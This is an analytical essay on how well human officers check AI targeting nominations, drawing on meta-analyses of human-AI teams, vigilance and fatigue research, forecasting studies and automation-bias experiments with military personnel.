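The sharper reviewer in the example makes 95 mistakes in 1,000, so she is about as accurate as the software. If her mistakes were independent of the software's, she would let through nine or ten of the 100 wrong nominations. She lets through 50, which means the correlation between her mistakes and the software's is 0.46. For the weaker reviewer, it is 0.68. An army that measured only its officers' accuracy would badly overestimate how well they catch the software's mistakes.

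Errors can coincide because a plywood decoy looks like a launcher to everyone, or because the advice itself leads people to the same mistake. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) gave people advice during a virtual-reality drone search. When wrong advice came instantly, simulated groups of eight got only 74 per cent of those cases right, against 100 per cent when wrong advice came after a delay. However, the slower adviser was also more accurate overall.

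A second officer at the same screen therefore helps less than one might expect. If a strike needed approval from two officers, each as good as the sharper reviewer, they would approve 25 wrong nominations if their mistakes on those nominations were independent, and about 38 if the mistakes had a correlation of 0.5. Requiring the second approval would also block more right nominations. A call to the village analyst may be a better check. Guo and colleagues also derive a level of correlation above which no rule for weighing two answers by their confidence can beat the better judge. However, their simple formula for that level holds only near chance accuracy, and they exclude discussions that produce new answers, as a call to the analyst might.

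### How many reviewers it takes

At 20 seconds each, a length that journalists have reported for some reviews in Gaza, the 1,000 nominations take 5.6 hours of one person's time. At five minutes each they take 83 hours. If the extra time turned a weaker reviewer into a sharper one, which is an assumption, it would prevent 30 wrong approvals at a cost of about 2.6 working hours apiece. That is cheap for a life, but the headquarters needs the people on duty when the nominations arrive. How busy they will be is their *utilisation*:

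utilisation = arrivals per hour × hours per case ÷ number of reviewers

If the 1,000 nominations arrive over 24 hours, about 42 arrive each hour. At five minutes each, they are enough work for three and a half people. Three reviewers would have a utilisation of 1.16, so they would fall further behind every hour and end the day with 136 nominations unreviewed.

Four reviewers would have a utilisation of 0.87, which looks like a comfortable margin. But nominations come in bursts and some take longer than others, and reviewers who sit idle at dawn cannot save that time for the rush at noon. The closer utilisation is to 1, the less spare time there is to clear one backlog before the next burst adds to it. For a single reviewer, with random arrivals and review times that vary at random, the textbook result is

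average wait = average review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With five-minute reviews, a nomination waits an average of 5 minutes when utilisation is 0.5, 20 minutes at 0.8, 45 minutes at 0.9 and over an hour and a half at 0.95. Waits are shorter when reviewers share one queue, because whoever is free takes the next case. Under the same assumptions, the average wait with four reviewers is still nearly seven minutes, but the truck at the farm may be gone in four. A fifth reviewer cuts the average wait to just over a minute. Real arrivals are probably more uneven than this, since a single convoy can trigger thirty nominations at once.

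A headquarters that cannot find a fifth reviewer can let some nominations expire or tell its officers to hurry. Hurrying is tempting because any harm it does is hard to see. If the three overloaded reviewers cut each review to three minutes, their utilisation falls to 0.69 and the backlog disappears, but any extra wrong approvals would not show up in the queue figures.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

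To see how often real teams do better than either the person or the machine alone, Vaccaro and colleagues registered a plan in advance, screened 5,126 papers and kept 74. These reported 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. This let them pool studies of doctors reading scans with studies of online workers spotting fake hotel reviews.

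On the measures the experimenters chose, people working with the software did better on average than people alone, with a g of 0.64. But they did worse on average than whichever partner, the person or the software, was better alone, with a g of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as the officer does, human-AI teams did worse on average than the better partner alone (−0.27). Teams did better than that partner on average (+0.19) when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but this figure rests on only 34 results and the true difference could easily be zero.

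Which partner was stronger mattered even more. The combination beat both partners when people were better than the machine (g = 0.46), but fell short of the machine when the machine was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design on different tasks, people alone scored 81 per cent on photographs of birds, the software 73 and the two together 90. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the software 73 and the two together 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

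Comparing the team with the better of the two partners working alone is a demanding test. The higher of two noisy averages is often partly luck, so the better partner looks a little better than it is, particularly in small studies. A commander also does not know which partner is stronger until somebody has run the trials. The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one system. Showing people an explanation of the machine's advice, or its confidence in that advice, made no significant difference. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, much as the officer does. Only three experiments gave the person and the machine separate parts of the job.

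### Replications, critiques and stronger models

Most of these experiments used older image and text classifiers, so the technology they tested is now dated. The losses may also have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same three researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a successor that covers only generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and will repeat the work as new papers appear. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations again did worse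 than the better of the two partners working alone, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

This replication uses new studies but has the same authors and much the same method. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. The confidence intervals of the two reviews overlap, so the lower figure does not show that teams have got worse. The review includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models, but it gives no sign that generative AI has brought complementarity.

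Research on doctors points the same way. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of clinicians who worked with language models. In the studies that tested both, clinicians working with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. The three studies that measured time found no overall saving.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) re-examined seven clinical studies in which medical staff gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one.

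| Task | Staff alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk on bowel video | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% |

The team did better than either partner alone only in the three studies where the staff were the stronger partner, and only narrowly in the X-ray study. Campagner and colleagues also prove a result that applies to the 1,000 nominations. If the machine is the stronger partner, and the person changes nothing when the two agree, the team beats both if and only if more than half of the person's overrides are right. The sharper reviewer meets this condition because 50 of her 95 rejections are right, but the weaker reviewer,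 with 20 right out of 65, does not.

They call the losing pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that people lean too heavily on a strong AI and stop correcting it. But in their own counts from the four losing studies, staff kept a wrong answer against correct advice 1,339 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 169 times, so most of the damage came from rejecting correct advice. People may be especially reluctant to drop an answer they have just committed to, and the AI in all four studies was simulated, so the balance could be different for an officer who sees the software's label first.

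*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports one exception to the general pattern. People who managed stock with proposals from a language model scored about 10 per cent higher than whichever did better alone, the person or the model. However, a conventional optimisation program advised everybody, so even people working without the language model had help from software.

The most serious criticism of the 2024 result is that participants typically had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed all 74 papers and found that the typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. In the 10 papers where participants got feedback, teams did slightly better on average than the better partner alone (g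 = 0.12). In the rest they did worse (g = −0.17), but the difference between the two groups is uncertain. The difference was clearer where the machine also explained its advice, with an average g of −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it, though the second figure rests on 24 results and could be zero. No experiment deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

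If Berger and colleagues are right, the 2024 average is lower than what people could achieve with practice. But it may be about right for the officer, who gets little feedback outside training.

Stronger models make the machine alone harder to beat. *AutoAnalysis* found that AI alone was already significantly better than people alone on decision tasks, and about level with them on creation tasks. Suppose that better software makes only 10 wrong nominations in 1,000, and that the sharper reviewer still rejects half of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. She now turns away about 50 launchers to catch 5 lorries, and correct decisions fall from 990 without her review to about 945 with it. Her review helps only if a wrong strike is at least about ten times as bad as a missed launcher, even though her eyesight and judgement haven't changed. She ought to overrule the software much less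 often, but sluggish beta, the tendency to adjust a decision threshold too little when the odds change, suggests that she won't adjust enough.

The officer could instead do a different part of the job from the software. In the *AutoAnalysis* experiments, teams compared better with the stronger partner working alone when person and machine divided the work, though this too is only a correlation. At the farm, the software could identify the vehicle while the officer spent her four minutes finding out who is in the house.

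## Studies of fatigue, stress and inconsistency in people working without AI

The calculations so far assumed that each reviewer's skill was fixed, so the sharper one catches half of the wrong nominations at any hour. But people get worse during a long watch, after a night without sleep and sometimes when they are afraid. A fair trial of decision-support software therefore has to test officers with and without it at the same hour and in the same state. If an army tests unaided officers by day and officers using the software by night, it may blame the software for mistakes caused by tiredness.

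### Two hours of watching a pointer

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators, who were well trained and motivated, missed more German submarines in the Bay of Biscay the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simple imitation of their screen, in which a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps. Observers watched it for two hours and reported the rare double steps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a steep early loss of accuracy followed by a slower one. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter about tank crews, puts the loss at about 10 per cent in the first half-hour.

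Psychologists call this loss the *vigilance decrement*. As Klein and Feltmate recount in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Mackworth could reduce or remove it by giving observers a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

Later researchers have repeated the finding many times. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, in which people's sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell targets from everything else, fell by an average of 0.71 between the first and last parts of a watch. This figure is measured in units of the unexplained variation in people's scores over time. That variation is usually smaller than the spread between people, so the figure is not comparable with the g values for human-AI teams.

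Vigilance can decline within minutes. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) asked 595 students to press a key whenever a faint 0 appeared among Ds and backward Ds, at a rate of about one symbol a second. The nine-minute task had five blocks separated by ten-second pauses. Among students who received no feedback, d′ fell by about 0.7 from the first block to the last (d = −1.43). Among those who saw an accuracy score in each pause, it fell by about 0.1 (d = −0.19). Both groups had the same rest, so the scores must have made the difference. This counts against the idea that watching simply drains a limited supply of mental energy.

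The officer's headquarters could give her a similar score by slipping in old cases with known answers.

Whether real watches show the same loss is less certain. A 1977 report from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, cites a critic who pointed out that studies of closely simulated sonar or radar search had never found a decline of this form. The National Academies chapter describes experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. But in another experiment, people who watched three displays at once began to decline from the first signal. Perhaps some variety keeps people alert but too much overloads them.

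A watchkeeper who reports fewer targets may have become worse at recognising them, may require more evidence before reporting one, or may have stopped looking for a while. Researchers have argued since the 1960s over how much each contributes, partly because the usual measures mix them up. Suppose a watchkeeper reports 90 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of other events, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 3.6. She then starts to require more evidence (a stricter criterion). She sees as well as before, but her hits fall to 78 per cent and her false alarms to about 0.2 per cent. In a test with 100 non-targets she will probably raise no false alarms, and a common correction replaces that zero with 1 per cent. Her d′ is then 3.1, so she appears to have lost sensitivity although only her criterion has changed.

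One team tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals from a stream of other words. The stream included words for other kinds of animal, to produce enough false alarms to measure. When the team compared the targets with only these near misses, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared but the stricter criterion remained. Klein and Feltmate think it would go too far to say that people never lose sensitivity on watch, but they also describe a re-analysis of a large study that found evidence of lapses, periods when people fail to respond at all, instead of lost sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still count the cause of the decrement among the field's central unsolved problems.

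If lapses of attention account for a large part of human error, software could help a good deal. An officer who looks away from a drone feed to answer the radio may miss a launcher for a reason unrelated to how visible it is. Recognition software is no more likely than usual to miss that launcher, so their errors are close to independent.

### Rare targets and rare mistakes

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In the original experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. These people could have looked for longer. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, the signal in most vigilance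 experiments vanishes at once, whereas a scan stays in view until the searcher moves on. Eye-tracking studies of baggage search, reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, indicate that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched once with targets in about half of the images and once with targets in 30 per cent or fewer, most often 2 to 5 per cent. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (g = −1.80, 95 per cent confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the larger and more precise studies found the smallest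 shifts. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified.

When a machine is usually right, its mistakes are the rare targets that a reviewer must find. If the sharper reviewer, whose d′ is 1.64, sets her criterion to make as many correct decisions as possible, she should catch 79 per cent of the wrong nominations when half of all nominations are wrong, 30 per cent when one in ten is wrong, and 2 per cent when one in a hundred is wrong. When mistakes are that rare, nearly every doubt she has is a false alarm, so she scores best by ignoring almost all of them. People usually adjust less than this, and an officer who dreads killing a farmer has good reason to stay suspicious. But the earlier example of better software, with only 10 mistakes in 1,000 nominations, assumed that she would still reject half of the mistakes, which now looks optimistic.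 This reasoning applies a result about finding objects to finding errors, which is a different job because errors have no common appearance.

Feedback has had mixed effects. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, people who were told after every image whether they had been right shifted their criterion more than people who got no feedback, presumably because the feedback usually showed that there had been nothing to find. The students in the nine-minute task did benefit from feedback, perhaps because they received it as a summary after each block and one symbol in six was a target. The evidence on summaries in rare-target search comes from a single publication, which found no reliable effect on people's criterion.

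An officer who never learns the outcome might err in the opposite direction. In some experiments, people who sorted ambiguous items one at a time without feedback broadened a category as its members became rarer, including items they had previously left out. If launchers become scarce and nobody corrects her, an officer may start to classify ambiguous trucks as launchers. Experiments on searching through images have not reliably produced this reversal.

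Caruso and colleagues found no sign that expertise protects people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners, though neither figure separates the effect of rarity from the other difficulties of those jobs. The same paper reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher who worked with the first. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also produced more false alarms, which for the officer would mean rejecting more real launchers. Age may help slightly, since Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, found a smaller effect in older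 people.

### Nights without sleep

Sleep researchers often use a test of about ten minutes in which a person stops a timer as soon as it appears. Klein and Feltmate report that both partial and total sleep loss have moderate to large effects on test performance. The best-known military work comes from "Hell Week", a stage of US Navy SEAL training in which candidates hardly sleep. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a meta-analysis from 2026, reports that 72 hours of Hell Week markedly reduced trainees' shooting accuracy and slowed their reactions.

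Harris Lieberman and colleagues gave SEAL trainees 100, 200 or 300 milligrams of caffeine during Hell Week, after about 72 hours awake. The two larger doses improved vigilance and reaction time, according to the *International society of sports nutrition position stand*, and did not make the trainees' shooting less accurate, according to the caffeine meta-analysis. In *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods*, Kamimori, McLellan and colleagues (2014) reported these improvements in 20 special forces personnel who stayed awake for three successive nights and slept for four hours each afternoon. These studies show that a stimulant can restore some of the performance lost to lack of sleep. They provide little evidence about whether a tired officer would notice the washing on the line. Hell Week also keeps trainees cold, wet and exercising, so their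 losses can't all be attributed to lack of sleep.

*Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites a review in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep deprivation to riskier decisions. It also cites an anonymous survey of 679 American soldiers in Afghanistan, in which those who slept too little were more likely to have accidents and make mistakes. Soldiers on the hardest missions probably slept least and had the most chances to make mistakes, so the survey cannot show that lost sleep was the cause.

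In Norway, Olsen and colleagues tested officer cadets who had slept for two and a half hours a night over five days. They measured moral reasoning with a P-score, roughly the percentage of weight a person gives to principled arguments when ranking reasons for a choice. Rested cadets averaged 35, and their scores fell when they were short of sleep. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, which reports these results, found a similar but considerably smaller fall during ordinary night work. The Norwegian cadets who scored highest when rested had the largest falls. Sleep loss may affect principled reasoning first, but people who score unusually high on one test also tend to score lower on the next. A lower P-score is not the same as a worse decision. *Battlefield ethics training* cites an experiment in which people without sleep took longer over moral decisions but did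 not make worse ones.

Most participants in military sleep studies are very young. *Effects of overnight military training and acute battle stress* tested 45 conscripts, aged 20 on average, in a mock battle after either a normal night's sleep or a night of training. *Ad libitum caffeine consumption, cognitive performance, and sleep in special forces soldiers* (Erez, Lieberman and colleagues, 2024) followed 28 Israeli soldiers, aged about 20 and a half on average, through a 96-hour exercise. An officer who approves strikes is likely to be older and to have worked many night shifts. She can also ask a colleague to read the next nomination, postpone work that can wait until morning, or go to bed, while participants in a reaction-time test can do none of these things. Fatigue may therefore impair experienced crews less than the laboratory figures suggest. However, these crews may also overestimate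 how well they are coping, and the studies do not show which effect is larger.

### Deciding whether to shoot

Soldiers and police officers who face a possible attacker have far less time than the officer at her screen. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* reports an experiment in which suspects with a gun pointed at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire, while officers already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to shoot back. An officer who waits to see the weapon come up will on average fire second, so she has to act on a prediction that will sometimes be wrong.

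*Heart rate of fire* reports on 410 realistic simulations that included at least one person who was not hostile. In two kinds of scenario, one of which contained no legitimate target, participants fired on someone they should not have in about 20 per cent of runs. The rate was about 6 per cent in a third kind, where people's hostility could change, but that figure is based on only four errors in 68 runs. Error rates like these are the baseline for judging a sight or headset that labels people as armed. Because they vary with the scenario, the comparison has to use the same scenarios with and without the device.

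*A Reasonable Officer* concludes from earlier studies that bodily arousal, including from fear, can improve shooting and threat decisions when it suits the situation, but that too much or too little causes errors. Attention also seems to matter a great deal. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (2026) reviews 15 eye-tracking studies, nine of which asked people to shoot or hold fire, and finds that accurate decisions are associated with looking in the right place. In one of the studies, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased the share of their gaze on the suspect's hand from 18 to 71 per cent during the encounter. Good officers may look at the hand because they have already judged the situation well, so a device that draws other officers' eyes to it might not make them decide as well.

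Real engagements combine stresses that experimenters try to separate. When Ramos authorised fire on the wrong location in Afghanistan, his platoon had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, taken casualties and fought for twenty hours. He could hear the unease in his squad leaders' voices. Any of these could have affected his decision, but he might have made the same one without them, since all his sources agreed.

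These error rates do not apply to the officer in the headquarters, because she is not in immediate danger of being shot. They are more relevant to the patrol that sends her a report.

### What analysts mean by "likely"

Some of the evidence on a targeting officer's screen comes from intelligence analysts, who usually express uncertainty in words. In 1961, before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, American military planners gave the plan for exiles to invade Cuba about a 30 per cent chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the assessment expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

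Different interpretations of a word such as "likely" create noise, or inconsistency between decisions, even when the analyst has judged the odds perfectly. Suppose two commanders will each approve a strike if the chance that a launcher is present is at least 70 per cent. If one takes "likely" to mean 60 per cent and the other 80 per cent, the first will refuse the strike and the second will approve it on the basis of the same report. Software that gives a score such as 0.87 removes this ambiguity, though the score still needs testing.

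Analysts also disagree about what counts as good analysis. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* summarises a study in which Marcoci and colleagues asked people to grade intelligence reports against the official American standards. Individual raters were so inconsistent that it took at least three to grade a report reliably. An agency that wants to know whether a language model improves its reports will need at least three graders per report, or their disagreements could hide the difference. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) criticise agencies for adopting standards of good practice without systematically testing whether they work, and suggest that some may make analysis worse.

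Yet analysts did well when researchers checked their forecasts against events. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that analysts in a Canadian assessment unit had written over about six years as part of their normal work. In one, which Mandel quotes in the magazine Policy Options, the analysts judged it "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

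The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events given a 75 per cent chance happened about 75 per cent of the time. They also discriminated well, as analysts mostly gave high probabilities to events that occurred and low ones to events that did not. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The main fault was underconfidence, so an analyst who said 75 per cent could often have said more. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) found much the same in a larger set of forecasts.

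These results are hard to reconcile with Kahneman and Klein's view that long-range political forecasters cannot develop trustworthy intuition. This may be partly because strategic analysts don't rely on intuition alone. They have days or weeks to work, and colleagues read their drafts. Some of their questions are also easy, because most pairs of countries do not go to war in any given six months. And in the second study, only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts used words that the researchers could convert into numbers and score. Analysts may well write most vaguely when they are least sure, in which case the unscored forecasts would include many of the worst.

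Even so, the findings count against assuming that any software would beat human judgement, though they come from people who had more time than the officer's four minutes. The Canadian unit was also unusual in having a record to check. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, write that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. If such an organisation gives its analysts a language model, it will have no earlier scores to compare with the new ones.

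## Experiments in which military personnel accept or reject machine advice

Experimenters can test whether people follow good advice and refuse bad advice by using cases whose answers are already known. Several teams, three of which recruited military personnel, have shown people a possible target, given them a machine's opinion and recorded how they responded. The results look contradictory. Civilians sometimes followed the machine too readily, Israeli personnel trusted it less than they trusted human analysts, and Australian cadets seem to have ignored it.

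### Nine thousand civilians and a partly hidden aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's from a few features, such as wing and tail shape. They first practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

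After about eight in nine of their answers, participants read that an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" had identified the aircraft as friendly or hostile, and they could keep their answer or change it. The message described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. The researchers scored this from a short quiz, what participants had heard about AI, and their experience of programming and of products that use AI. Their model predicts that people with the lowest scores switch 20 per cent of the time, those somewhere in the middle 25 per cent, and those with the highest scores 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn see this curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the overconfidence of people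 who know a little about a subject. They think novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts rely on it about as much as they should.

Switching is a poor measure of over-reliance, though, because the 25 per cent includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which are good uses of the advice, as well as the reverse. The results for people who had done badly in practice are better evidence. When those in this group who knew little about AI changed an answer to match the algorithm's, they were right about half the time, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew most. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad.

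Few participants were near the expert end of the curve. About three-quarters scored below 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 out of 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly. The effects were also small. Harder pictures raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as well tested raised it by 1.7. Together, the variables in that model explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in whether people switched. The rest came from other factors, perhaps including careless clicking.

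The experimenters chose at random whether the advice would be right, so it was right about half the time. Since each question had two possible answers, the advice was no more accurate than guessing. Participants could not discover this, because they got feedback only during practice.

### West Point cadets against civilians of the same age

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In practice, the cadets got 77 per cent of the pictures right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

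The cadets' scores count against Horowitz and Kahn's reason for using the general public, which was that soldiers had no reason to perform differently at identifying aircraft. The scores also change how the civilians' behaviour should be interpreted, because someone who is guessing ought to follow a well-tested system when she reads that it disagrees with her.

Kahn and colleagues based their main comparison on only the five easier pictures, in which a careful participant could see enough to check the advice. They report that the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. They call not following correct advice "algorithm aversion", and report it in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias but just as reluctant to accept correct advice.

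Both pairs of figures depend on the denominator. Four of the nine kinds of message contained AI advice, so 236 cadets who each judged five easier pictures should have produced about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues report. The 3.9 per cent is therefore almost certainly a share of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow.

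| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, if those were half | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of trials with correct advice, if those were half | 88.8% | 90.2% |

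The researchers also fitted a statistical model to only the trials with wrong advice. It predicts that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, very close to the 7.8 and 18.0 per cent in the table. So the assumption that half the advice was wrong looks sound, and both groups followed wrong advice about twice as often as a reader would infer from the published percentages.

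The same assumption leads to an odd result for correct advice. People who were good at the task would often have given the correct answer already, so they would be unlikely to have rejected correct advice nine times in ten. The count of rejections probably includes cadets who answered "enemy", saw that the algorithm gave the same answer, and had nothing to change.

If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as on the practice pictures, the advice matched them in about 199 of the 258 trials with correct advice. In the other 59, the cadets kept their wrong answer about 30 times, or half the time. For the civilians, the same reasoning gives 382 disagreements and 304 refusals, or 80 per cent. These figures are rough, because the timed pictures were harder than the practice ones. If the cadets were right at first only 65 per cent of the time, they refused about two-thirds of the corrections.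 Even so, cadets may well have been more willing than civilians to accept a correction. Kahn and colleagues had predicted this but thought they had failed to find it.

On the same assumptions, the cadets yielded to wrong advice in only about one in ten disagreements, but to correct advice in half, so they told the two apart fairly well. This reconstruction supports the claim that cadets are better calibrated than civilians and casts doubt on the claim that the two groups are equally averse.

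Algorithm aversion is a doubtful name for the cadets' behaviour, because the advice was probably worse than their own judgement. The algorithm was right half the time, while the cadets, at least in practice, were right 77 per cent of the time. The cadets also deferred to human analysts about as rarely as to the algorithm, so they seem to have been generally reluctant to change their minds.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the message described the adviser as well tested as when it described it as still in testing, while the matched civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets trust a system in proportion to the evidence for it. But the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were relying on a claim about testing, which is sensible if armies report testing honestly, but an exaggerated claim would presumably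 have misled them too.

### What made the cadets different

In the model of trials with wrong advice, only being a cadet predicted whether a participant followed it. Knowledge and experience of AI, trust in AI and practice score did not. So although West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored much higher than the civilians on knowledge of it, the model does not support education as the explanation for the difference between the groups. The lack of a link with knowledge and experience does not fit easily with the curve in the nine-country survey, but a model that looks for a straight-line relationship could miss a curve that rises and then falls.

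The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to training. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025. The civilians came from nine countries, and 57 per cent of them were women, against 28 per cent of the cadets. The academy selects its students. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets whom the course director emailed completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. The cadets may also have tried harder. The civilians' practice scores suggest that many of them did not understand the task or did not care about it.

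Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the evidence, because no one trained some cadets and not others to compare the results. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the cause. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment does not show whether a sergeant who has worked on radar for fifteen years would do better or worse than a cadet.

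### Giving way to a robot's random advice

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had people make simulated decisions about whether to kill. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice carried no information, yet participants reversed decisions when the robot disagreed.

The cost of such deference depends on how good the person was to begin with. Let p be the share of her first answers that are right, and s the share of disagreements in which she gives way. Random advice on a two-way question contradicts her half the time, so her final accuracy is

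p − (s/2)(2p − 1)

If a machine's advice is right 50 per cent of the time, a person who is initially right 77 per cent of the time and gives way in half of the disagreements ends up right 63.5 per cent of the time. If she always gives way, her accuracy falls to 50 per cent. Someone who starts at 52 per cent and gives way in half of the disagreements falls only to 51 per cent, because she had almost no skill to lose. Deference to such advice therefore harms an army most among its best people, and a trial that recruits people who cannot do the task will hardly detect the harm, however often they defer.

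People in these experiments deferred to machine advice on decisions about killing. This counts against the expectation that high stakes make people wary of machines.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with a replica of a real AI targeting system's interface and functions. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether soldiers would defer more to the machine,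 because it seems objective and efficient, or less, because of its limits and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its errors.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

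This experiment is strong evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's advice to an officer's. Legal scholars often assume this preference, but few have tested it, as Shereshevsky complains. The experiment also has a far larger sample than the other military experiments, and its screen is closer to a real one.

People can trust a machine less than they trust analysts and still trust it too much. Suppose that only 50 of 100 proposed strikes deserve approval, and that participants approve 80 when analysts propose them and 65 when software does. They trust the software less, but they still approve at least 15 of its proposals that they should have rejected. To rule out automation bias, a researcher has to know which of the software's proposals are wrong and count how many of the wrong ones participants approve. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions scenarios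 with a known right answer.

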